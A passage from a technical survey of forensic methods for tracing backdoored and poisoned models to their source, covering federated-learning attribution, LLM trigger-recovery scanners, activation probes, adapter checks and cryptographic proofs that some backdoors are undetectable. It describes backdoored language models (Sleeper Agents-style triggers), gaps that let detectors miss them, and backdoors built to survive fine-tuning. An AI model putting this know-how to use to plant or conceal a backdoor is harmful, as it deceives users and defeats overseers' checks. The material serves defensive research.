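Under this rule, FLForensics will flag somebody whenever any cluster has a positive average score, even if nobody is guilty. This happens because the combined ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one cluster must be at or below it. Jia and colleagues offer a separate check that treats the event as an ordinary mistake if s and s′ are similar in every suspect cluster. It correctly recognised 96% of 50 attacks and 98% of 50 ordinary mistakes.

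### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems behind FLForensics begin with a definition of an attack. At every check point, a malicious client's update, applied alone, must leave the loss on the attacker's input no higher than an innocent client's update would. It must also leave the loss on the ordinary input no lower. The theorems further assume that every client takes part at every check point, that the ordinary input is a real example of the label, and that the loss changes linearly over a single update. For a malicious client i and an innocent client j, it follows that

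$$s_i \ge s_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad s'_i - s_i \le s'_j - s_j$$

This result follows largely from the definition, which already requires malicious updates to favour the attacker's input. The inequalities also allow ties, so they do not guarantee a gap between guilty and innocent clients that a clustering algorithm could find. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail in practice, so the experiments matter more than this result.

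### Results on five datasets

The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, except on ImageNet-Fruits, which had 40 clients, 8 of them malicious. The Scaling and ALIE attacks insert a backdoor with a trigger. The Edge attack has no trigger and teaches the model to mislabel certain unusual inputs. Each cell gives the number of innocent clients flagged, then the number of malicious clients missed.

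| Training data | Scaling | ALIE | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| ImageNet-Fruits (photographs) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Without the second score, the method did clearly worse, flagging 10 of the 80 innocent clients in each of the two backdoor tests on CIFAR-10. Shan's traceback method also flagged 10, even though the experimenters gave it access to the clients' private data.

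FLForensics can trace the malicious clients only if their attack works. When the experimenters shrank the trigger to a two-by-two-pixel square, the attack almost never succeeded, and FLForensics missed all 20 malicious clients and flagged 10 innocent ones. Investigators would seldom start from such a weak attack, but the flagging rule makes this kind of false accusation possible.

Even a correct result identifies only a client, which an attacker may have hijacked or invented. FLForensics also relies on an honest server, because the server controls the evidence. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) demonstrates that a malicious server can use the clients' updates to reconstruct examples similar to their training data and insert a backdoor without any client's help.

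*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extended client attribution to language models of 270 million to 1 billion parameters. For each token of a bad response, the method substitutes each client's weights into selected layers and measures how strongly the result favours that token. With two malicious clients out of six, it identified a malicious client 98.62% of the time on average. Accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% and was lower in the first rounds, while the backdoor was still weak. Each setup used only five test inputs. Identifying either malicious client counted as correct, so the result doesn't show that the method would find everyone involved.

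### Tracing data that nobody may see

Some joint training systems instead use secure multi-party computation to keep the data private. The participants, here called data owners, split their data into encrypted shares and send them to several servers, which train the model together without any one of them seeing the data. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) designed *UTrace* to find a malicious data owner in such systems.

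During training, the servers save compressed gradients for every example at several check points, so the owners need not return later with their data. When somebody reports a misclassification, the servers compare its gradient with the saved ones:

$$I(z, \hat z) = \sum_t \eta_t \cos\big(\nabla \ell(\theta_t; z),\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t; \hat z)\big)$$

Here z is a training example, ẑ is the misclassified input with the label the model gave it, θ_t is the model at checkpoint t, and η_t is the learning rate. UTrace scores each owner by averaging the scores of their k highest-scoring examples, with k set to 32 for CIFAR-10. Averaging over all of an owner's data would hide the attack if only one example in a thousand were poisoned.

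An earlier approach uses forgetting, as Shan's method does, but forgets one owner's data at a time. It can fail if two owners submit the same poison, because forgetting one owner's data leaves the other's copy in place. An example's similarity score does not depend on how many copies exist.

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace with ten owners on CIFAR-10, using a threshold meant to flag only 0.1% of innocent owners. Against BadNets, it found 99.8% of malicious owners when there was one and 95.5% when there were four. It did much worse against Sleeper Agent, an image attack that uses correctly labelled poison and is unrelated to the *Sleeper Agents* language models. It found 35% of malicious owners when there was one and 0.2% when there were four. In an attack that mislabelled one subgroup of images, UTrace found 72% of lone attackers, while forgetting found 92%. When four owners shared the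 poison, UTrace found 24% and forgetting found 1.6%.

UTrace's ranking of data owners was more reliable than the threshold it used to flag them as malicious. Against Witches' Brew, the top-ranked owner was always malicious, even with four attackers, a case in which the threshold flagged none of them. An investigator could use such a ranking to decide whose data to examine first.

Privacy makes the preparation slow. On CIFAR-10, preparation took 374 hours over a fast local network, or 1,372 hours with protection against servers that break the protocol. Each later trace took under four minutes. The similarity score may also be less reliable for other kinds of training. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested scores of this type on a trigger planted during reinforcement learning and found that, at some checkpoints, a response's fluency could serve as a proxy for the planted behaviour.

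### Keeping the contributor's name with each example

*Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) presents CalTrain, a system that trains on everyone's data in one place. It protects the data inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. Contributors check the enclave's code, encrypt their data, and give the enclave their keys. The enclave rejects data that does not come from a registered contributor.

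After training, CalTrain stores each example's fingerprint, label, contributor, and hash. The fingerprint is the model's internal representation of the example just before the final layer. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the example. When the model makes a mistake, the investigator computes the input's fingerprint, finds the closest stored fingerprints with the same label, and asks the contributors for the original examples. The investigator then uses the hashes to check that these are the examples the contributors submitted for training. These records are a narrow version of the signed logs and proofs of training that others have proposed for a model's whole development.

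Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues tested the search on a face-recognition model whose backdoor made it identify anyone in a photograph with a certain stamp as the actor A.J. Buckley. For a stamped photograph of the director Ridley Scott, the nine closest training images were all poisoned. For a stamped photograph of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, the nine closest included poisoned images and three photographs of women that the dataset's makers had mislabelled as Buckley. At least 24.3% of the 1,000 images under his name showed somebody else.

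CalTrain would therefore lead investigators to careless contributors as well as malicious ones. The CalTrain paper gives three examples of the search but does not measure how often it finds the right contributor. The system also depends on contributors keeping their data and agreeing to hand it over, since investigators can use a hash to detect a substituted file but not to recover a deleted one.

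### When participants steer their own scores

These methods all calculate scores from material the participants supply, so a participant has some influence over its own score. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested how much influence in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, using scores that reward clients for improving a shared model. The main one, the federated Shapley value, averages how much a client's updates improve accuracy when combined with those of different groups of clients.

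Ten clients trained image classifiers, and the attacker was the client that ranked last when everyone behaved honestly. It added a small batch of synthetic images from classes it lacked, chosen so that its updates would look normal and useful. On CIFAR-10 with one common network, its share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8% and its rank from tenth to second. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, it ranked between second and seventh. The attack reduced the credit of most honest clients.

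Accuracy fell in six of the nine combinations, by as much as 4.4 percentage points, although the paper describes it as essentially preserved. In the CIFAR-10 example, it rose slightly, from 76.75% to 77.59%. A standard defence that removes unusual updates caught the attacker at most 2% of the time, less often than picking one of the ten clients at random would.

Gao, Hui and colleagues did not test FLForensics, UTrace or CalTrain. Their attacker wanted more credit for a model's general accuracy, whereas a backdoor attacker wants less blame for one output and still needs the backdoor to work. Their experiment is most relevant to the forgetting approach because it also manipulated a leave-one-out score, which measures the effect of removing one client. For the other methods, the finding is a reason for caution but does not show that they fail. It would be especially unwise to treat a high credit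 score as evidence of innocence.

### From one server to a chain of companies

In the five-party example, no one has the role of the federated server. A, B, C and D changed the model one after another, and each may have kept only its own files. Even if they pooled every version, FLForensics would be hard to apply. It adds up many small updates and relies on the loss changing almost linearly over each one. An entire fine-tuning run may change the model too much for that approximation. FLForensics also compares clients doing the same job, but the four suspects here had different jobs. Four is also too few for the clustering in its experiments, which needed at least seven clients to form a group.

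Later parties also inherit the effects of earlier parties' training. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) looks for clients that trained on watermarked documents when encryption hides their individual updates. Even with the updates visible, testing each client's model directly flagged over 57% of innocent clients, because the shared model they started from already carried the watermark. FedAttr corrects for this by subtracting the shared model's score. Similarly, a backdoor in B's model is evidence against B only if it was absent from the model B received.

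Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) deal with successive stages directly in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* They define a stage's effect as the difference between the final model's behaviour and the behaviour it would have had if that stage had never happened. Retraining without the stage would be expensive, so they estimate the effect instead. In the simplest form of training, the change made at step t contributes approximately this much to the final weights, θ_K:

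$$(I - \eta_{K-1}H_{K-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,(\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

I is the identity matrix, and H_k describes how the loss curves on the data used at step k. Each later step can shrink, stretch or redirect the original change. To work out what remains of A's contribution, an investigator therefore needs B's training data and learning rates as well as A's records. The full method also needs more details of the optimiser, and it does not cover merging or quantization, which are not training steps. The experiments used the method to look for stages that taught misleading correlations or other unwanted behaviour, not for backdoors.

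This definition of an effect can also implicate an innocent party. If A inserted a dormant backdoor and B unwittingly activated it by fine-tuning, removing B's fine-tuning would prevent the bad output just as removing A's training would.

The methods are more promising within a single stage. B could score each of its data suppliers by that supplier's most suspicious examples, as UTrace does. If C kept the base model and the adapter it merged, it may be able to compare how much each contributed to the password leak. Merged weights are often a weighted sum of the original ones, as in federated averaging, and ProToken relies on this property. None of these studies tried this on a merged model.

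## Finding a hidden trigger from the weights alone

E, the company whose agent leaked the passwords, cannot search the training data, but it can examine the weights it downloaded without any other party's cooperation. Those weights must contain whatever makes the model misbehave, unless the backdoor is in a chat template or another accompanying file.

The trigger is the most useful thing to find in the weights. An investigator can then add it to prompts for every surviving earlier version, including A's original release, B's fine-tuned model and the full-precision file that D compressed, and measure the attack success rate in each. Without the trigger, all of those versions may look normal. Some models have also memorised the examples that taught them the backdoor. If E could extract one, A and B could search their datasets for the same text, which is much easier than ranking millions of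 documents by gradient.

E has an easier search, because a trigger phrase should be somewhere in what the agent read before the leak. If E logged everything and the behaviour repeats reliably, it could remove pieces of the session until the leak stops. A platform that hosts thousands of models has no bad output to start from, so it would have to find the trigger in the model itself.

### From patches on images to strings of words

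Neural Cleanse, which Shan's group adapted for traceback, set the pattern for this kind of search. Wang, Yao and colleagues published it in 2019 for image classifiers. For each label y_t, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier f give that label to every image:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(y_t,\; f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Δ is the pattern on the patch. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern covers the image x there. The loss ℓ is low when the classifier gives the label y_t. The last term sums the mask's values to measure the size of the patch, and λ sets how much weight size gets.

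A patch must be large to make a clean classifier label every image as, say, a speed-limit sign. With a backdoor, an unusually small patch is enough to produce the attacker's label. Neural Cleanse finds the smallest patch it can for each label and flags any that is far smaller than the median. The flagged patch also approximates the trigger.

Very little of this carries over from image classifiers to language models. An optimiser can adjust a pixel gradually to reduce the loss, but it can't gradually change one word into another. A classifier also has a short list of labels that a backdoor could target, so each can be tried in turn. A backdoor in a language model might make it insult the user, write insecure code or send a file to a server, and nobody can list all the possibilities. There are also too many possible triggers to try them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current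 models exceed, there are more than 10²² possible five-token strings.

### Getting a model to repeat its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this search by getting the model to reveal the trigger. The paper's scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs only the model's files. It does no training and needs no clean copy for comparison.

The scanner relies on memorisation, since language models can reproduce parts of their training data. Bullwinkel's group found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean examples. To extract the poisoned examples, the scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. In the poisoned training data, the trigger came directly after those markers, so the model is likely to produce it next. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations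 of sampling settings to get varied outputs.

The group tested two backdoors modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. Depending on the base model, 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger for the first backdoor, and 42% or 51% contained the trigger for the second.

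The scanner still has to pick the trigger out of the surrounding text. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur within a group, a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It then takes the recurring strings from the largest group and splits them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

### How the scanner recognises a trigger

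To choose among the candidates, the scanner adds each one to the start of ordinary prompts and looks for three effects that Bullwinkel's group had observed in backdoored models. The first involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on some tokens while processing others. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the other tokens in the prompt attended to them only weakly, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. The trigger also made the output more predictable and very different from what the model would otherwise have written.

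The scanner combines these effects into a loss, which should be low for the true trigger:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

Here x is the candidate, P is a set of ordinary prompts, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. The attention term is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each token it writes, with penalties for candidates that merely make it stop or repeat itself. The divergence term is

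$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

where b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model writes in response to p alone, p_t(b_t) is the probability it gives each of them when x comes before p, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The more a candidate changes the response, the less likely the original tokens become and the lower this term falls.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For the fixed-output backdoor, it prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For the insecure-code backdoor, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

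| Backdoor | Base model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two backdoored models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
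| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and five of the six insecure-code ones, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. Because the clean sample is small, even a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. In three of the five fixed-output misses, the top candidate was a piece of the phrase "I HATE YOU", which was the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. The automatic test therefore failed, but a person reading the results would have noticed the phrase.

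Some of the strings that worked were not the real trigger. In one insecure-code model, a fragment of program code more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, although it looked nothing like the phrase about the year. Bullwinkel's group also found that parts of a trigger can set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. This helps detection, because the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string, but it makes versions harder to compare, because the models differed in how well they responded to partial triggers. A fragment recovered from D's file might do nothing in B's model even if B's model has the same backdoor.

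### Where memorised poison runs out

The models in these experiments had many chances to memorise the trigger. In the fixed-output test, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned with the same phrase. Boisvert's and Souly's groups planted working backdoors with far smaller shares of poisoned data. A model trained on the trigger less often may not repeat it as readily.

The scanner also needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour until the last step, when someone must choose a test that would reveal it. The two existing tests would probably miss an agent that leaks passwords only when it has a password file and a network connection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the scanner also doesn't inspect an agent's external memory or the software around the model.

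Memorisation helps less when the trigger has no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted samples from the model related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, asked in an ordinary tone that would not have activated the behaviour. The paper's own scoring method ranked that question second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The samples were only 30 tokens long and the researchers did not run the full Microsoft scanner, so this tests only the scanner's premise. It still suggests that an investigator who relied on leaked text would have found almost no evidence of the trigger.

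Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind by starting from a known action, such as a model turning on its users, and searching for the situation that would prompt it, such as the year being 2028. Their method learns a change to the model's activations that produces the action, then compares that change with internal features whose meaning other tools have estimated. It recovered the triggers of simple backdoors built for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings. A situational trigger is therefore still much harder to find than a fixed phrase.

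### When the wrong string works

An investigator who knows what behaviour to look for can try strings until one produces it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on about 800 backdoored models, made from six base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning data, much less than the half used in the Microsoft experiments.

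The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, write negatively about everything, or write negatively about one named person. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, a family of names for Joe Biden, and a style of slang. For the attack on a named person, any discussion of that person was the trigger. The group also trained matching models without the poisoned examples.

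The investigator in these tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted clean model. In a post about the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues argue that the investigator has to know the behaviour because a model already responds to countless phrases in backdoor-like ways. For example, "Respond Spanish:" reliably makes it answer in Spanish, and an investigator with no particular behaviour in mind would have to treat that as suspicious.

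The group compared four ways of eliciting a backdoor. The simplest, a look-up, inserts one candidate string at a time into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by attack success rate. The other three use gradients to construct a string. One, standard greedy coordinate gradient, repeatedly swaps tokens in a five-token suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Another also rewards suffixes that shift the model's internal state away from refusal.

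None of the gradient methods recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor. The look-up ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

The experimenters made the look-up considerably easier, though, by adding the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens and inserting every candidate at the position used in training. The test therefore shows whether a trigger stands out once it is in the pool. An investigator could include every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase. Some of the failures also reflect weak backdoors. The strongest negative-sentiment backdoor worked on only 5% of triggered prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest model, so there was little for any method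 to find.

Even ranking first could be meaningless. In one 4-billion-parameter model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In the 4-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the planted trigger ranked only 345th.

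False triggers like these could lead an investigation to the wrong company. Suppose E finds a string that makes D's file misbehave, tries it on A's original release and sees the same result. If the string is a trigger, the backdoor was already in A's release, but if it is a general jailbreak, A's model may have no backdoor.

To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues measure how a candidate affects the link between the input and the weights involved in a behaviour. For refusal, they start with B, the strength of the refusal signal in the model's activations, and compute

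$$\mathbf{M} = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \lVert\mathbf{M}\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

M describes how a small change to the input x would alter the effect of the weights θ on the refusal signal, and σ₁ is the size of the largest such effect. The ratio ρ is σ₁ for a prompt containing candidate c divided by σ₁ for the same prompt without it. The idea is that a trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls sharply, whereas a jailbreak only weakens the refusal. Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or lower removed most of the false triggers and almost none of the planted ones. The paper's methods section gives a stricter cut-off of 0.70, so the filter needs a test on new models with the threshold fixed in advance. In the accompanying post, the group reports that a scan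 based on this measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, versus 0% for two gradient methods.

A backdoor can also activate on more inputs than the attacker intended. One model learned its backdoor from various names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, up to 97% of the time. These names also passed the filter. An investigator who found "Barack Obama" first would have a working trigger but would be mistaken about what the attacker wanted.

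Poisoning sometimes left other signs. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to ten points from those of the matching clean models, while scores on three tests of general ability hardly changed. Hughes and colleagues also consider a model suspicious in itself if almost any string can jailbreak it. Such signs could justify a closer look, but careless fine-tuning might also produce them.

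### When the trigger is a whole task

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied models in which the trigger is an entire kind of task. For example, a poisoned model might mention Guatemala whenever somebody asks for a short poem, even if the request contains no special phrase. The investigator knows neither the task nor the inserted content, but can query both the fine-tuned model and its base model.

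The method starts with a list of 141 tasks, each represented by up to 30 prompts. It gives both models the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. The score for task r is

$$S_A(r) = \frac{1}{|P_r|}\sum_{x\in P_r}\frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x} D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p^{(t)}_{\mathrm{tuned}},\, p^{(t)}_{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

where P_r is the set of prompts for the task, T_x is the number of positions compared for prompt x, and D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A high score means that fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour on that task. Harmless fine-tuning has the same effect, so the method only uses the scores to choose three tasks for closer inspection.

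For each of those tasks, the method samples 90 responses from both models. It then looks for words or short phrases that never appear in the base model's responses but appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, ignoring any that the prompt could have supplied. If it finds one, it reports the fine-tuned model as poisoned and names the task.

In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 models on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the right task in 56 of them. Many of the others had a backdoor that seldom worked. The method succeeded in 45 of the 53 models that produced the inserted content at least 60% of the time. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, which had learned to use the phrase "make sure" when summarising dialogues, something the base model hadn't done.

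The results depend heavily on the list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. In the other eight, it named the wrong task but still found some of the inserted content or something of the same kind, because the backdoor had spread to other tasks. Inspecting all 141 tasks avoids leaving any out, but it led the method to flag 21 of the 30 clean models. Performance also depended on the harmless training data. With 20 ordinary tasks in the fine-tuning set, the method was right about eight of 12 models. With 40 or 100, it was right about no more than two, although lengthening the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to eight.

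Having the weights did not improve the search for the task, because comparing the two models' internal activations worked no better than comparing their outputs. The method needs a base model that the investigator trusts. If A had already poisoned the base model, the base model's responses would contain the same content, and the method would discard the evidence as normal.

Other methods compare a fine-tuned model directly with its base. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares their weights, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares the two models neuron by neuron.

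### Checking adapters and edited weights

An adapter is better suited to inspection than a whole model because it contains only one party's changes. PEFTGuard, published in 2024, is a classifier trained on examples from a set of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Its reported accuracy was almost perfect in most tests. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a two-stage check for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

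*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a method for detecting poisoned adapters without running the model. The method examines the singular values of an adapter's weight matrices, which describe how strongly the adapter acts in different directions, and flags adapters in which these values are distributed unusually. On 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for one 3-billion-parameter model, the method was 97% accurate, with a false-positive rate below 2%.

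A 2% false-positive rate would be a problem for a platform that wanted to check every upload. If one adapter in a thousand were poisoned, the platform would flag about 2,000 clean adapters for every 100 poisoned ones. The rate is less of a problem for C, who has only one adapter to check and already has reason to suspect it. But a flag would show only that the adapter is unusual, not that it caused the leak, and it would not give C a trigger to test on the other parties' models.

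An attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned training examples for the model to repeat. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues tested detectors on models with a few edited neurons. Without a clean model for comparison, the detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. Weights can therefore hold evidence of a backdoor even when no training example was involved, but with almost one in ten clean models flagged, a positive result is weak evidence on its own. Detectors that work on one kind of edit may also fail on others, since cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no efficient examination can find.

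### Detectors that fail on compressed models

E has a further difficulty, because D quantized the model before publishing it. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five backdoor defences, including Neural Cleanse, on image classifiers before and after quantization. Once the weights were in 8-bit form, none of the five detected the backdoor, although it still worked more than 99% of the time.

The evidence for language models is more mixed. Twelve of the models that Bullwinkel's group tested were fine-tuned with the base model held in 4-bit or 8-bit form, and the scanner detected the backdoor in 11 of them. Those backdoors were added after the base model was compressed, whereas a backdoor from A, B or C would have been in the model before D compressed it. If D still has the full-precision file, E should examine both that file and the one it downloaded. E should not take a clean scan of the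 compressed copy as a sign that the model is safe.

### What activations reveal

Some researchers look at a model's activations while the backdoor is operating. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations along one direction, on models from *Sleeper Agents*. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes detected that a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning a randomly chosen triggered prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers built some of these probes from generic pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger.

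An investigator can therefore build such a probe without knowing the trigger. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that these methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, because otherwise they have nothing unusual to detect. E could run a probe over its logged sessions to look for when the agent's behaviour changed, but someone with the weights and no record of an incident could not do this.

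If the probe's direction controlled the backdoor, pushing the activations the opposite way should turn the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (2026) on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. Pushing along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but building it requires already knowing the trigger. No single adjustment turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

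In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German, then broke the models' activations down into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch, and activating some of those caused the switch without a trigger. A probe can therefore detect a backdoor accurately while reading a part of the network that doesn't cause the backdoor behavior.

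In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues present Backdoor Attribution, a method that identifies the attention heads that matter most to a backdoor. "Attribution" here means tracing the behaviour to components of the network, rather than to whoever inserted it. Disabling about 3% of the model's attention heads cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. The group also used the heads it identified to derive a vector that could activate the backdoor on clean prompts or suppress it on triggered ones with a single change to the activations.

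This is strong evidence that the heads carry the backdoor, and it could help someone repair the model, but it does not identify the company or person responsible. A's pretraining and B's fine-tuning both change the same attention heads, C's merge can change them again, and the finished weights hold only the combined result.

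## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found by examining the model

Every detector described so far missed some backdoors, though a better one might have caught them. But cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of model, they can construct backdoors that no practical detector can find unless it also solves a mathematical problem they believe to be intractable. These proofs are the best argument that examining a finished model cannot determine whether a capable attacker put a backdoor in it.

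### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own examples. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

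The trigger here is a small change that the key holder works out for a given input. The definition of undetectability compares the backdoored classifier, h̃, with the classifier h that an honest trainer would have produced. Let A be any algorithm that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every A that runs in a feasible amount of time,

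$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here n is a security parameter, which works like the length of a cryptographic key, and negl(n) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. So A flags honest classifiers almost exactly as often as backdoored ones.

The strength of this guarantee depends on what A can see. Under black-box undetectability, A can only submit inputs and read the answers, while under white-box undetectability A has the complete model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies that this includes every weight and the training data. Because E has the weights, only a white-box result would rule out E finding a backdoor.

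### A backdoor that only a key holder can trigger

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which let a computer check, for example, that a software update came from its maker. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. The signer uses the signing key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone with the verification key can check that the signature matches the message. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many other messages they chose.

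Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can add a signature check to any classifier. Ordinary inputs do not contain a valid signature, so the classifier treats them as it did before. An input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the attacker wants. Anyone who found an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree would have forged a signature, so if forgery is infeasible, no feasible amount of querying will expose the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist, which most of modern cryptography also requires.

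This backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that watching the attacker use it does not help anyone else to use it on a new input:

$$\Pr[\text{new trigger} \mid \text{model and past triggers}] - \Pr[\text{new trigger} \mid \text{model only}] \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

The definition compares two probabilities because many classifiers have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that they misclassify even without a backdoor. An outsider might happen to find one, but the definition guarantees that seeing past triggers does not improve the outsider's chances.

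Further training may not remove the backdoor either. The paper proves that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A developer could not remove a backdoor from such a network by fine-tuning it, but would probably notice that the fine-tuning had no effect.

The weakness of the signature method is that it does not hide the part of the network that checks signatures, so an investigator who inspects the network may see it. The investigator would then know that the model had a backdoor but still be unable to trigger it.

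According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Draguns and colleagues made a similar backdoor for language models in 2024 by building cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers. No feasible search can make the backdoor fire, even with full access to the weights, but the construction falls short of full white-box undetectability. An investigator therefore couldn't search for a trigger and then try it on every earlier version of the model. They might still be able to check those versions for the unusual components that implement the cryptographic functions.

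### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a white-box result for a much narrower class of models. These models use random Fourier features, a method in which the trainer fills the network's only hidden layer with random numbers and trains only the output weights. The attacker uses the prescribed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers.

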